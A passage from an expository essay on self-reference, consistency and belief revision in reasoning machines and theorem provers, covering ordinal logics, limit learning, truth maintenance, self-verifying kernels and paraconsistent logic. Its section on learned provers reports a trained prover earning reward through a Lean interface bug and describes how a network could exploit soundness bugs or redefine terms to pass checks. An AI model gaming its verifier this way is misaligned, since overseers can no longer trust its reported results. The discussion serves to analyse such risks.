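Every true sentence of this form therefore has a proof at stage ω+1. Turing commented that the theorem "as usual is of no value", because anyone who accepts the notation as genuine has already assumed S.

He also showed that no mechanical test can pick out the genuine notations. If there were such a test, a program could use it to list them all. One could then write a genuine notation for the sum of all the ordinals on the list, which would be larger than any of them. Turing divided mathematical work into intuition, which makes judgments without conscious reasoning, and ingenuity, which arranges the steps of a proof. In an ordinal logic, recognising that a notation is genuine takes intuition, and the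 remaining steps are mechanical.

### Choosing a path takes the answers

Turing conjectured that his method would reach every true sentence of arithmetic. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, recount how Solomon Feferman refuted the conjecture in 1962 and then proved it for a stronger kind of reflection. Turing's axioms treat each sentence separately, whereas each of Feferman's covers all the instances of a formula φ: "for every number x, if the theory proves φ(x), then φ(x)". One can prove any true sentence of arithmetic by repeatedly adding these axioms to Peano arithmetic along a suitable notation.

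The new proof by Pakhomov and colleagues shows clearly where the answers come from. For any sentence S of arithmetic, they construct a computable ordering L of numbers that has no endless descent exactly when S is true. The elements of L are finite attempts to build a refutation of S piece by piece, and an endless descent would be a completed refutation. Repeated reflection along L proves that induction along L is valid, and S follows. But a theory built along an ordering with an endless descent can't be trusted, so one must first know that L has none, which is equivalent to knowing that S is true.

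The paths can be short. The twin prime conjecture is that for every number there is a larger pair of primes that differ by 2. If it is true, the sharp bounds in the same paper imply that an ordering of length ω+1 is enough to prove it. Pakhomov and colleagues call Feferman's theorem a negative result because the length of the shortest successful path does not measure how hard a sentence is to prove.

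Feferman also proved that a single path can yield all the truths of arithmetic. However, according to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), no such path is definable even by a formula that begins "there is a set of numbers such that" and otherwise quantifies only over numbers. This means no program can follow one. If a program grows a theory along a fixed computable path, another program can list everything the theory will ever prove, so Gödel's first theorem applies to the whole list.

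### How the rules of a machine can change

A program that grows a theory follows fixed rules while its axioms change. Turing discussed a puzzle about this in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). A machine's rules should determine how it will react whatever its history, so they cannot change over time, and it seems impossible for the machine to learn new ones. Turing agreed that the complete rules stay fixed, but he explained that learning changes more modest rules, which are meant to hold only for a while. He suggested the Constitution of the United States as a parallel, presumably because ordinary laws can change without changing it.

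In a logical machine, the axioms can play the part of the ordinary laws. The machine stores them in memory as data, and a fixed program adds or deletes them. Deleting an axiom is then as mechanical as applying a rule of inference. The reply removes the paradox, but it does not ensure that the axioms in memory are consistent or true. That depends on the fixed program, including how it handles conflicts between axioms.

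### Answers that a machine may take back

In 1965 Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold each published a study of procedures that guess an answer, keep computing, and may revise the guess any finite number of times. Such a procedure succeeds if its guess eventually settles on the right answer. In *Experimental Logic as a Model of Developement of Mathematical Knowledge*, Godziszewski states this condition using a computable function g(x, t), which gives the guess about x at time t. A set is learnable in this sense if g(x, t) settles at 1 for every x in the set and at 0 for every other x.

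Consistency is an example. The machine starts with the answer "this theory is consistent" and searches through all proofs. If it finds a contradiction, it changes the answer to "inconsistent" and never changes it again. It can apply this procedure to its own theory and will end up with the correct answer, even though a consistent theory like Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. But if the theory is consistent, the search never ends, so it never confirms the answer. Logical induction, a method from 2016, similarly has a machine keep revising probabilities indefinitely.

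In the 1970s, Roberto Magari applied trial and error to whole sets of axioms with machines he called dialectical systems. *Trial and error mathematics* (Amidei, Andrews and colleagues, 2018) describes these machines and the authors' own variants. A machine proposes axioms in a fixed order and derives consequences as it goes. When it derives a contradiction, it looks for the first proposal that is inconsistent with the ones before it. Magari's original machine drops that proposal, while a variant replaces it with a revised version. The machine then returns to the later proposals. Its final theses are the sentences it eventually accepts and never drops again.

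Because of this procedure, the order of the proposals determines which axiom the machine rejects. Suppose a machine first proposes the law that every moved block stays where the machine put it, then the report that it put the white block on a ball, and finally the observation that the white block is not on the ball. The observation completes the contradiction, so the machine rejects the observation and keeps the law. If the designer puts the report and the observation first, the machine rejects the law instead and can replace it with a law about flat surfaces.

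Amidei and colleagues prove that if a machine keeps replacing the axiom at one position forever, no later position ever settles, because each replacement sends the machine back to that point. They call a system loopless if it never replaces the axiom at any position forever. A consistent loopless system whose rules include classical logic ends up with a complete theory, one that contains each sentence or its negation. They construct such a system for Peano arithmetic.

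### Experimental logics

A complete and consistent theory that contains Peano arithmetic does not contradict Gödel's first incompleteness theorem here, because that theorem applies to theories whose theorems a program can list, and no program can list the final theses of this machine. *Experimental logics and Δ⁰₂-theories* (Jeroslow, 1975) introduced a general model of such machines. In Godziszewski's presentation, an experimental logic H is a mechanical record of which justifications the machine accepts for which sentences at each time. A sentence is recurring if the machine accepts it infinitely often, and stable if from some time on the machine always accepts it with the same justification. H is convergent if every recurring sentence is stable. The theorems of H are its recurring sentences, which the thesis *Truth and Proof in the Long Run* calls provable in the long run.

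The theorems of convergent experimental logics form exactly the sets that are learnable in the limit, which logicians call the Δ⁰₂ sets. Jeroslow proved an incompleteness theorem for them. Let H be consistent and convergent, and let its theorems include those of Peano arithmetic and be closed under logical inference. Then H fails to prove some true sentence of the form "for all numbers, such and such a calculation holds". The proof that Godziszewski gives can be condensed a little. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence J for which H proves

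J ↔ J is not recurring.

Suppose J is not a theorem of H. Then J is not recurring, so there is a time t after which H never accepts it. The sentence "H never accepts J after time t" is true, and it implies J. Since H does not prove J, it does not prove this sentence either.

Now suppose J is a theorem. Because H is convergent, there are a time t and a justification y such that H accepts J with y at every time after t. The sentence expressing this fact is true, but it implies that J is recurring, and hence ¬J. If H proved that sentence, it would prove both J and ¬J, so a consistent H does not prove it.

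In both cases, the machine cannot prove a truth about its own record, namely that it has settled its opinion of J.

The theorem limits what a complete machine can achieve. *Godel-Rosser's Incompleteness Theorems for Non-Recursively Enumerable Theories* (2015) points out that Peano arithmetic has complete extensions that are learnable in the limit, but none of them contains all the true sentences of the form in Jeroslow's theorem. Because such a theory is complete, it contains the negation of a true sentence it lacks. The machine, though consistent, therefore settles permanently on a false claim that some calculation fails for some number. No finite search can refute this claim, because a larger number might still be the exception.

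A machine can avoid such errors if it gives up convergence. It can accept every general law about calculations until it finds a counterexample. It then ends up right about each individual law, after at most one reversal. But Godziszewski shows that the set of logical consequences of all the true laws, together with Peano arithmetic, is not learnable in the limit. So the machine accepts some sentences again and again without end, each time because of a new law that later fails.

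Jeroslow's model also has room for a machine that proves its own consistency. Feferman had used the necessary device in 1960 for another purpose. List the axioms of Peano arithmetic as A(1), A(2), A(3) and so on, and let a machine M hold each axiom A(k) until it finds a contradiction that follows from A(1) to A(k). M then drops A(k) permanently. The axioms that M keeps permanently are consistent, by a short argument:

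1. Suppose a contradiction follows from axioms that M keeps. Its proof uses only finitely many of them. Let A(k) be the last of these in the list.
2. Then A(1) to A(k) are inconsistent together, and M eventually finds a proof of this.
3. M therefore drops A(k), which contradicts the assumption that it keeps A(k).

Peano arithmetic can carry out this argument. Since it is in fact consistent, M never drops an axiom, and M's theorems are exactly those of Peano arithmetic, including the statement that the axioms M keeps are consistent. Gödel's second theorem does not apply, because "follows from the axioms that M keeps" fails internal necessitation, the condition that lets a theory prove □A → □□A. This consistency statement carries little information, though, because the same argument works for any list of axioms. Even if the list were inconsistent, M would drop the axioms that caused the contradiction.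 M cannot prove that it will keep all of Peano arithmetic, since that would amount to an ordinary proof that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

### Explanations that no observation refutes

*From Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem to the completeness of bot beliefs* (2023), by Pavlovic and Pavlovic, also describes a machine that settles on an irrefutable error. They combine updating with self-reference, and claim that bots and other automated learners are likely to converge to theories that are testable but unfalsifiable. In their framework, a belief is an expression in a universal language, which can be any complete programming language, and running the expression yields predictions.

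One of the two propositions they prove is that, for any process whose outcome depends on the explanation that people or machines adopt, there is an explanation that brings about what it predicts once it is adopted. The proof uses the substitution trick of the diagonal lemma, with programs in place of formulas. For example, a forecast that depositors will withdraw their money can cause a bank run. The paper's own examples include a social network that attracts its first users by telling them that more than half of their friends have already joined.

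The other proposition concerns any process that takes an input, changes its state and produces an output. Each such process has an explanation that predicts every output and how the explanation itself will have to change afterwards, so no later observation of the process can contradict the explanation.

Both propositions state that certain explanations exist, but neither includes a learner or a rule for finding them, so they don't support the claim about convergence. The explanation in the second proposition is also unfalsifiable for a harmless reason: it predicts the outputs correctly. An accurate simulation of the process would count as such an explanation. Pavlovic and Pavlovic acknowledge that they have tried their constructions only on toy examples. Jeroslow's theorem is a stronger reason for worry, because it shows that every machine that completes arithmetic in the limit will hold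 a false belief that no calculation can disprove.

### Revision by rule

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson approached the subject from another side in *On the Logic of Theory Change* (1985). They looked for conditions that every reasonable revision should satisfy, whatever program carries it out. Let K be the set of sentences that a machine accepts, including all their logical consequences. K + A contains everything that follows from K together with A. K * A is the result of revising K so that it accepts A. In the form now standard, the main postulates are:

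- Closure: K * A contains all its logical consequences.
- Success: K * A contains A.
- Inclusion: K * A contains nothing beyond K + A.
- Vacuity: if K does not contain ¬A, then K * A is simply K + A.
- Consistency: K * A is consistent unless A contradicts itself.
- Extensionality: if A and B are logically equivalent, then K * A and K * B are the same.

A recipe that goes back to the philosopher Isaac Levi produces such revisions in two steps. The first withdraws ¬A, together with enough other sentences that ¬A no longer follows, and the second adds A. The result is consistent because if the remaining sentences contradicted A, they would imply ¬A, which the first step was supposed to prevent.

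Suppose a machine in a waterworks accepts two sentences, "the valve is shut" and "if the valve is shut, nothing flows", and concludes that nothing flows. Then a sensor reports a flow. To accept the report without contradiction, the machine has to withdraw "nothing flows" and at least one of the two sentences that imply it. It can withdraw either one and keep the other.

The machine can keep "the valve is shut" and withdraw the law. After it adds the observation, it believes that water is flowing through a shut valve, so it may order a new one. If it instead keeps the law and withdraws "the valve is shut", the law and the observed flow imply that the valve is open, and the machine may try to close it.

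Both repairs satisfy all six postulates. The machine can also cautiously keep only what the two have in common, in which case it believes that there is flow but has no belief about whether the valve is open. To choose between the repairs, it must rank its sentences by which to give up first, and logic does not supply that ranking. If the designer ranks laws above reports about single objects, the machine concludes that the valve is open. The choice can also matter for the machine's goals, because a new law about valves can change which situations satisfy a goal stated in terms of valves.

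Neither repair allows for a broken sensor, because the success postulate requires the machine to accept every new report. After the camera fault in the blocks world, a machine that follows the postulates would withdraw the true sentence that the white block is on the floor and keep the camera's false report. It would stay consistent and so avoid explosion, but it would plan from a false description of the blocks.

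The postulates also conflict with accurate self-knowledge. Suppose a machine has no opinion on whether a pump is running, and its theory correctly includes the sentence "I do not believe that the pump is running". It then learns that the pump is running. Its theory did not contain the negation of this news, so by the vacuity postulate the machine must keep everything it accepted before, including the sentence about itself. But by the success postulate it must now believe that the pump is running, and if its self-knowledge remains accurate, its theory must also contain "I believe that the pump is running". The theory now contradicts itself, which the consistency postulate forbids. The derivation requires only that the machine keep track of its own opinions, and it does not use a liar sentence. One remedy is to attach times to such sentences, since "At noon I did not believe that the pump was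 running" remains true after the machine learns that the pump is running.

### Keeping the reasons

To revise a theory well, a machine needs a record of the reasons for each sentence. Jon Doyle built a program that keeps such a record and described it in *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979). The program works alongside a reasoner and labels each of the reasoner's sentences "in" if the reasoner currently believes it and "out" if not. A reason for a sentence can require some sentences to be in and others to be out. A sentence is in exactly when at least one of its reasons holds, and Doyle did not allow beliefs to support each other in a circle. Because a reason can depend on a sentence being out, the reasoner can assume something until evidence against it appears.

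For the waterworks, the records could be:

- SHUT is in as long as OPEN is out.
- LAW is in as long as EXCEPTION is out.
- DRY is in if SHUT and LAW are in.
- CONFLICT is in if DRY and FLOW are in.

When the sensor brings FLOW in, CONFLICT comes in too. The program traces the reasons for CONFLICT back to two assumptions, SHUT and LAW. If it gives up SHUT, it records a new reason for OPEN, namely that LAW and FLOW are in. OPEN comes in, and SHUT, DRY and CONFLICT go out. If an engineer later finds the sensor faulty, FLOW goes out, OPEN loses its only reason, and SHUT comes back in without any new observation of the valve. A program that had deleted "the valve is shut" would have to learn it again.

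Reasons that depend on a sentence's absence can produce something like the liar paradox. Let P be a sentence whose only reason is that P is "out". If the program labels P "in", the reason fails and P should be "out". If it labels P "out", the reason holds and P should be "in". No labelling is stable, so a program that keeps correcting the label will never stop. In Jeroslow's terms, P is recurring but not stable. Unlike an inconsistent theory, the network does not prove a contradiction.

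With two sentences the outcome is different. Suppose P is in exactly when Q is out, and Q is in exactly when P is out. They cannot both be in, since neither would have a valid reason, and they cannot both be out, since both would have one. That leaves two stable labellings, each with one sentence in and the other out. The reasons support both labellings equally, so what the machine believes may depend on which sentence the program examines first.

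### The price of staying consistent

Writing down each new axiom in Turing's sequence is mechanical and takes almost no computation. The sequence's consistency depends on the starting theory being true and on every infinite stage having a valid notation. No program can check these conditions in general.

Each step of a limiting procedure can also take little computation, but the number of steps has no computable bound. If a program could calculate, for every question, a time after which the guess will not change, the machine could wait until then and read off the answer. It could then decide whether any given program halts, which Turing showed in 1936 that no machine can do.

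The 1985 postulates require consistency after every revision, so each time new information A arrives, the machine has to find out whether its theory implies ¬A. For theories that contain arithmetic, no program can always answer that question. For a finite list of sentences about n yes-or-no facts, a program can try all 2ⁿ combinations of answers, but no known method is fast in all cases, since the problem is equivalent to satisfiability, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. The machine also has to choose a repair. If the waterworks has 20 valves, each with its own law, and the machine learns that water is flowing through all of them, there are 2²⁰ (1,048,576) minimal repairs.

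Doyle's method guarantees less. The program doesn't examine the content of sentences, so it resolves only the contradictions that the reasoner has found and reported. If no reason depends on a sentence being out, the program can label the whole network in time proportional to the network's size. If some reasons do, deciding whether a stable labelling exists is as hard as satisfiability. The proof represents each yes-or-no fact by a pair of sentences like P and Q above, one for "yes" and one for "no". For each condition of the form "at least one of these answers holds", it adds a sentence whose only reason is that all the listed answers and the sentence itself are out. If one of the answers is in, the added sentence is out. If none is, the added sentence behaves like the sentence with no stable label. The network therefore has a stable labelling exactly when some combination of answers meets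 all the conditions.

A machine can avoid most of this effort by repairing contradictions only when it finds them, as Magari's and Doyle's systems do. Its axioms may then be inconsistent for some time without anyone noticing. If the machine acts on what it proves, its safety during that time depends on whether it finds the contradiction before finding a proof that uses it to justify a harmful action.

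## Theorem provers that reason about themselves, from the 1970s

A theorem prover is a program that searches for formal proofs or helps people write them. Its users want to add new methods, but a faulty one could let the prover accept a contradiction and then, by explosion, prove every sentence. In the 1970s Robin Milner and his colleagues in Edinburgh dealt with this danger in a prover called LCF by separating a small, fixed kernel from the rest of the program.

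### How a prover extends itself

HOL Light, a descendant of LCF, has a kernel of about 400 lines with ten primitive rules of inference, according to Harrison's *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006). One rule takes the theorems s = t and t = u and returns the theorem s = u. The programming language has a type called "theorem", and only the kernel can create objects of that type. Users can write search methods as elaborate as they like, but a method can obtain a theorem only by calling the kernel's rules. A faulty method may run forever or prove something useless, but it can't turn a non-theorem into a theorem.

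This safety slows proofs down, because every small step passes through the kernel. Richard Weyhrauch offered a shortcut in his prover FOL, described in *Prolegomena to a Theory of Mechanized Formal Reasoning* (1980). FOL keeps a theory called META alongside the theory T in which the user works. META's axioms describe the sentences and proofs of T. If META proves □A, the statement that T proves A, a reflection rule lets the user write down A as a theorem of T. Suppose META proves that T has a proof of every formula that passes a truth-table test. FOL can then run the test on a long formula and accept it if it passes, without constructing the proof.

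The rule adds A to T only after META has proved □A for that particular A, and the designer, not T, vouches for the step from □A to A. T therefore never has to prove the reflection schema □A → A, which the rule resembles and which, by Löb's theorem, a consistent theory cannot prove for itself. If META's axioms are true, then □A is true, so A is already provable in T and the rule adds no new theorem. If META contains a false axiom, the rule can carry the error into T.

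Robert Boyer and J Moore made the prover itself check each shortcut, in *Metafunctions* (1981). Suppose a user writes a simplifier f that cancels equal terms on both sides of an equation, so that it turns p + (q + r) = q + s into p + r = s. The simplifier works on codes of expressions. A function val(x, a) computes the value of the expression with code x when a assigns values to its variables. Before the prover will run f, it must prove in its existing logic that

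val(f(x), a) = val(x, a)

for every expression code x and every assignment a. Once it has done so, it may replace an expression t by the simplified expression s, for the following reasons:

1. The prover runs f on ⌜t⌝ and gets ⌜s⌝.
2. By the theorem about f, val(⌜s⌝, a) = val(⌜t⌝, a).
3. The definition of val, worked out for these two expressions, gives val(⌜t⌝, a) = t and val(⌜s⌝, a) = s.
4. Therefore t = s.

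All four steps use only the logic that the prover had before it adopted f, so any theorem it proves with f also has a proof without f, though perhaps a far longer one. When there are hundreds of terms on each side, one run of f replaces thousands of steps of regrouping and reordering. The gain is only in speed, whereas adding a theory's consistency statement, as in Turing's sequences, gives the theory new theorems. Tarski's theorem does not rule out val, because val covers only functions that the user defined earlier, which do not include val itself.

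Jared Davis extended the method to the proof checker. His prover Milawa (2009) starts with a checker that accepts only primitive steps. A user can install a new checker C once the current one has accepted a proof that, whenever C accepts a formula A, the original checker would accept some proof of A. In symbols, this condition is "C accepts A → □A". It does not assert that A is true, so Löb's theorem does not prevent the current checker from proving it. Each successor can be faster and take larger steps, but all of them accept proofs of the same theorems.

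Milawa reasons about its own proofs and replaces a central part of its program without becoming inconsistent. But its axioms never change, so it doesn't refute the claim that provers stay consistent only because their designers withhold a dangerous power.

### Who checks the kernel

A kernel can itself contain errors, and early versions of the HOL provers had them in both the logic and the code. Harrison gives an example of a mistake the code must avoid. Suppose a function takes a variable x of type "boolean" and returns a different variable, also called x, of an unspecified type. If the program fills in "boolean" for the unspecified type without renaming either variable, the two become one. The function then returns the input it previously ignored, which makes a contradiction easy to derive.

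Harrison set out to verify HOL Light using HOL Light. By Gödel's second theorem he could not expect HOL, the logic of the prover, to prove its own consistency. He proved two neighbouring results:

- HOL with an additional axiom I proves that HOL is consistent.
- HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.

Both proofs construct a model. HOL's axiom of infinity provides an infinite type of individuals, from which the logic can form the type of all sets of individuals, the type of all sets of those sets, and so on. A model needs one collection large enough to hold the whole series, and HOL can't prove that such a collection exists. The additional axiom, I, states that one does, which ordinary set theory can prove. Without the axiom of infinity, the model needs only one individual. Every type is then finite, and an infinite set, which full HOL has, can hold them all. The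 two proofs are otherwise almost identical.

Harrison argued that the second result is useful even though nobody uses HOL without infinity for ordinary mathematics. He said that almost all the bugs found in such kernels concerned the renaming of variables. These bugs produce a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity, so a proof about a detailed model of the code would expose them in either case. His model left out the rules by which users define new constants and types, and it replaced some features of the programming language with simpler equivalents. A bug in HOL Light could also have produced a false proof that HOL Light has no bugs. Harrison thought it unlikely that a bug nobody had met elsewhere would appear in just this proof, and a different prover, Isabelle/HOL, could check the proof log.

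Other work built on this formalisation. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) used a version with defined constants and an assumption about very large sets to obtain a reflection principle. In 2022 Oskar Abrahamsson and colleagues presented Candle, a version of HOL Light whose soundness proof extends to the machine code. That proof also rests on an assumption about sets that HOL cannot prove.

Lean is the proof assistant behind much recent work with AI. While Lean 3 was in use, nobody reported a soundness bug in its kernel, meaning a bug that lets the kernel accept a false statement. According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), developers then added features to the Lean 4 kernel for speed, including built-in arithmetic on large numbers, and introduced some soundness bugs in the process. Two of the changes also altered the logic enough that an earlier consistency proof no longer applied directly. *Lean4Lean* presents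 a second checker, written in Lean itself, and begins to verify it against a formal description of Lean's logic. That verification was only partly complete in 2024.

Independent checkers reduce the risk of accepting a false theorem, even without a proof that the prover is correct. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a large collaboration on algebraic laws, checked its results with Lean4Lean and with a tool that replays every declaration in the kernel from scratch. A false theorem would then go undetected only if separate programs happened to share a mistake.

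### Provers that learn

A learned prover divides the work in the same way. A neural network proposes proofs and changes with training, while the axioms and the kernel stay fixed. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its 2025 prover by reinforcement learning, rewarding the network when Lean accepted its proof. Training cannot make the logic inconsistent, because nothing the network learns becomes an axiom. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that users need not trust the automation around a kernel, since the kernel rejects an invalid proof whatever produced it.

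The division works for large proofs. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes how the language model Claude Opus 4.6 proved that one stage of a compiler preserves the meaning of programs. Paraskevopoulou guided the model but wrote none of the proof, which was about 7,800 lines long in the proof assistant Rocq and took about 96 hours. Human experts had needed several months for a related proof of 5,300 lines, but the model had the advantage of using their proof as a template.

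Training adds a danger that human users rarely pose. Rewarding a network for every accepted proof also rewards it for proofs that the software accepts wrongly. A soundness bug could earn more reward than any theorem, because a proof of one false statement would let the network "prove" everything else by explosion. DeepSeek found a similar problem outside the kernel, where some of its prover's apparent solutions had passed only because of a bug in Lean's user interface. The bug affected how Lean reported results, so the case doesn't show a network defeating the kernel's logic, but it does show that training can find weaknesses nobody intended to reward.

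Even with a perfect kernel, a correct proof of a badly formulated theorem can be mathematically meaningless, as *The Equational Theories Project* points out. Suppose the compiler theorem says that two programs "behave alike", but the definition of "behave alike" covers only programs that stop within ten steps. The kernel would accept a proof, and the compiler could still break every longer program. A network that may write definitions as well as proofs can therefore keep the formula of its goal while changing what the formula means. The kernel only checks proofs against formulas, so people have to check the definitions themselves.

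HOL and Lean allow self-reference. Both contain arithmetic, so the diagonal lemma applies to them, and Harrison used HOL to describe HOL's own syntax and proofs. This contradicts half of the claim that provers stay consistent because their designers withheld self-reference, axiom revision or both. The designers do restrict the free revision of axioms. A user can add an axiom to either system by hand, but the kernel then guarantees only that the theorems follow from the axioms. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on.

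### Languages for one's own beliefs

A theorem prover works on mathematics and has little need to refer to its own beliefs, but a general reasoner does need to. Montague showed that a theory can be inconsistent when it treats knowledge as a predicate of sentences. In the 1980s several logicians looked for axioms that would let a general reasoner refer to any of its beliefs and stay consistent.

Donald Perlis started from truth, in *Languages with Self-Reference I* (1985). He adapted an idea of Paul Gilmore's and replaced Tarski's schema True(⌜A⌝) ↔ A with

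True(⌜A⌝) ↔ A*,

where A* is the result of changing every part of A of the form ¬True(⌜B⌝) into True(⌜¬B⌝). For a sentence about blocks nothing changes, because it has no such part. Now let Q be the liar sentence ¬True(⌜Q⌝). Then Q* is True(⌜¬Q⌝), and the schema yields

True(⌜Q⌝) ↔ True(⌜¬Q⌝).

Tarski's contradiction does not follow, because the predicate True may apply to neither Q nor ¬Q. In that case ¬True(⌜Q⌝) holds, and this is Q itself. The theory can therefore include Q without including True(⌜Q⌝). This result is odd, but allowing it keeps Perlis's language consistent.

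In *Languages with Self-Reference II* (1988), Perlis applied the device to knowledge and belief. The axiom that whatever the machine knows is true becomes K(⌜A⌝) → A*. For Montague's sentence L, which is ¬K(⌜L⌝), this says only that if the machine knows L, it also knows ¬L, so Montague's contradiction no longer follows. Even with Perlis's axiom, the contradiction returns if a designer keeps necessitation and adds that the machine never knows both a sentence and its negation. It then follows that the machine does not know L, which is what L says, so by necessitation the machine knows L.

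In *The Consistency of Syntactical Treatments of Knowledge* (1986), Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque restricted the axioms and left the language unchanged. In modal logic, where K is an operator, axioms such as "if the machine knows A, then A" apply only to sentences that modal logic can express. When K is a predicate, the same axioms apply to many more sentences, including L. Des Rivières and Levesque allowed only the instances that translate a modal sentence, and showed that the predicate theory is then consistent if the modal one is. The language still contains L, as well as sentences like "everything I know about the blocks came from the camera". But the theory no longer has the axiom "if the machine knows L, then L", so Montague's derivation fails at line 2.

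More recently, *Reasoning Around Paradox with Grounded Deduction* (Ford, 2024) changes the rules of proof so that a user can define a sentence L as its own negation, ¬L. Some rules of inference require an additional premise about the type of a sentence, roughly that it has a truth value. To refute A by deriving a contradiction from it, one must first show that A is either true or false. Any attempt to show this for L is circular, which blocks the paradox. Ordinary proofs take more work because they must establish the same premise for harmless sentences.

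### A logic whose theories prove themselves inconsistent

Carl Hewitt instead responded to the paradoxes by accepting contradictions in the theories of Direct Logic, which he designed for reasoning about large, inconsistent software systems. His earlier paper, *Common sense for concurrency and strong paraconsistency using unstratified inference and reflection*, calls the mathematical fragment of the logic "evidently consistent" and presents a proof of inconsistency only for theories that reflect on their own inferences. *Common sense for concurrency and inconsistency robustness using Direct Logic* (Hewitt, 2008) states the result for theories in Direct Logic generally.

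With □A for "the theory infers A", the proof runs in essence as follows. U plays the part of Gödel's sentence.

1. U ↔ ¬□U, by a fixed-point theorem like the diagonal lemma.
2. From U the theory infers ¬□U, by line 1.
3. From □U the theory infers □¬□U. Hewitt's "soundness" rule turns an inference from A to B into one from □A to □B.
4. ¬□U, by "self-refutation". If A leads to □¬A, this rule allows the theory to infer ¬A. Here A is □U.
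5. U, from lines 1 and 4.
6. □U, by "adequacy", which says that if the theory infers a sentence, it infers that it does so.
7. ¬U, from lines 1 and 6.

Peano arithmetic also proves the counterparts of lines 1 to 3, but it differs from Direct Logic at line 4. To get from A → □¬A to ¬A, classical logic also needs □¬A → ¬A, an instance of the reflection schema. The self-refutation rule implicitly assumes this sentence. Hewitt records an objection from the logician Albert Visser, who told him that all but one of the self-refutation principles are invalid in provability logic, the standard modal logic of □.

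A simpler case shows how strong the rule is. Let A be □(0 = 1). A classical theory that meets the provability conditions proves that if it proves 0 = 1, it proves everything, including ¬□(0 = 1). So it proves A → □¬A. If it also had Hewitt's rule, it could infer ¬□(0 = 1), which states that the theory is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the theory would then be inconsistent.

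Hewitt proves a version of Löb's theorem for Direct Logic and warns that if □A led to A for every A, the theory could infer every sentence the theorem covers. He therefore rejects the full reflection schema, but the self-refutation rule still contains enough of it to derive both U and ¬U.

The derivation is evidence about only one set of rules. It needs the self-referential sentence, the soundness rule, adequacy and self-refutation. Peano arithmetic has all of these except self-refutation, and it remains consistent. None of the seven lines involves learning, so a theory in Direct Logic would be inconsistent before its first observation.

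Hewitt later decided that the foundation of mathematics should be consistent, because a contradiction there would be a security hole, though he kept inconsistency-tolerant reasoning for software and other practical matters. *Inconsistency Robustness in Foundations* (Hewitt, 2009) gives every sentence a type, with a grammar that builds each sentence from others already constructed. According to Hewitt, the fixed points needed for sentences like U then do not exist.

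The typed system also contains a very short proof of its own consistency. Suppose mathematics is inconsistent. Then it proves some sentence and its negation. By the rule that whatever it proves holds, both hold, which is a contradiction. So mathematics is consistent. Hewitt notes that the argument works regardless of the other axioms. This is also its weakness, because an inconsistent theory with the same rules would contain the same proof. As separate evidence of consistency, *Strong Types for Direct Logic* (Hewitt 2017) argues that strong types block all known paradoxes. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out unknown ones.

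Types may also fail to keep self-reference out, because Gödel built his sentence from arithmetic on codes, which a rule about grammar does not forbid. If a machine can check the typed system's proofs, the system can express "some number codes a proof of the sentence with code n", and the diagonal lemma applies to that formula. If the system could also identify its own notion of proof with this formula, the rule that whatever is provable holds would lead to a contradiction by Löb's theorem. Hewitt blocks the identification by allowing more sentences than any list can contain, including one for every real number, and by denying that the theorems can be provably listed. That could preserve consistency, but the result is no longer a formal system that a computer can run in full.

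### Living with a contradiction

Direct Logic is a paraconsistent logic, which means that a contradiction does not prove every sentence. One of the simplest paraconsistent logics is Graham Priest's Logic of Paradox (1979), which lets a sentence be true, false or both. An inference in it is valid if the conclusion is true or both whenever every premise is true or both.

In the blocks world, the camera fault made on(white, floor) both true and false, so the sentence and its denial are each at least true. The proof of explosion first inferred on(white, floor) ∨ (Do(a) → G), which is at least true because its first half is. It then inferred Do(a) → G from this disjunction and the denial. But if sweeping the blocks off the table ruins the tower, Do(a) → G is only false. Priest's logic therefore rejects the second inference, because its premises are at least true and its conclusion is not.

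The rejected step, from "A or B" and "not A" to B, is called disjunctive syllogism, and people use it constantly. Without it, a waterworks machine that has stored "the valve is open or the sensor is broken" and then receives "the sensor is not broken" cannot conclude that the valve is open. Since "if A then B" means "not A or B" in this logic, the machine also cannot infer B from A and "if A then B". Some later systems allow such steps by default and withdraw them when the premises turn out to be contradictory, so new information can remove an earlier conclusion.

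Hewitt considered disjunctive syllogism too natural in software engineering to give up, so Direct Logic instead drops the earlier step, from A to "A or B", together with general proof by contradiction. But without that step, the machine cannot combine "valve 3 is open" with the law "if valve 3 or valve 4 is open, water flows" to infer that water flows, so an engineer has to write a separate law for each valve.

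The rules listed in *Common sense for concurrency and inconsistency robustness using Direct Logic* nevertheless let the forbidden step back in. Let the theory infer both A and ¬A, and let B be any sentence:

1. A ∧ (B ∨ ¬B), since the logic has "B or not B" for every B.
2. (A ∧ B) ∨ (A ∧ ¬B), by the distributive law for "and" over "or".
3. ((A ∧ B) ∨ A) ∧ ((A ∧ B) ∨ ¬B), by the distributive law for "or" over "and".
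4. (A ∧ B) ∨ A, the first half of line 3.
5. (A ∨ A) ∧ (B ∨ A), by the distributive law again.
6. B ∨ A, the second half of line 5.
7. B, from line 6 and ¬A by disjunctive syllogism.

The logic includes all of these laws, so a contradiction proves everything after all. Together with the proof about U, this means every theory under those rules infers every sentence. Repairing the logic requires giving up at least one more law, such as "B or not B" for arbitrary B.

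Avoiding explosion is also a low standard. Hewitt illustrates this with a joke rule under which any contradiction proves that the moon is made of green cheese, but nothing else. A logic with this rule is still paraconsistent. For a machine that acts on proofs, the harmful case would be a rule under which any contradiction proves that sweeping the table achieves the goal.

### Noticing a contradiction and responding to it

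Even if a contradiction does no other harm, a machine that contains one has a false belief. Anderson and Perlis argue in *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement* (2005) that contradictions are inevitable in a real agent and useful once it finds them, because they point to something that needs repair. No program can detect every contradiction in a sufficiently expressive theory, so Anderson and Perlis aim only to handle the ones the agent finds.

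Their method is based on active logic, in which each inference takes one time step and the theory contains a sentence stating the current step. If P and ¬P are both present at step i, the system adds the sentence Contra(i, P, ¬P) at step i + 1. It normally carries each belief forward to the next step, but not if the belief's negation is also present, so neither P nor ¬P passes automatically to step i + 1. Active logic resolves contradictions as part of its reasoning, whereas truth maintenance systems leave this to a separate process.

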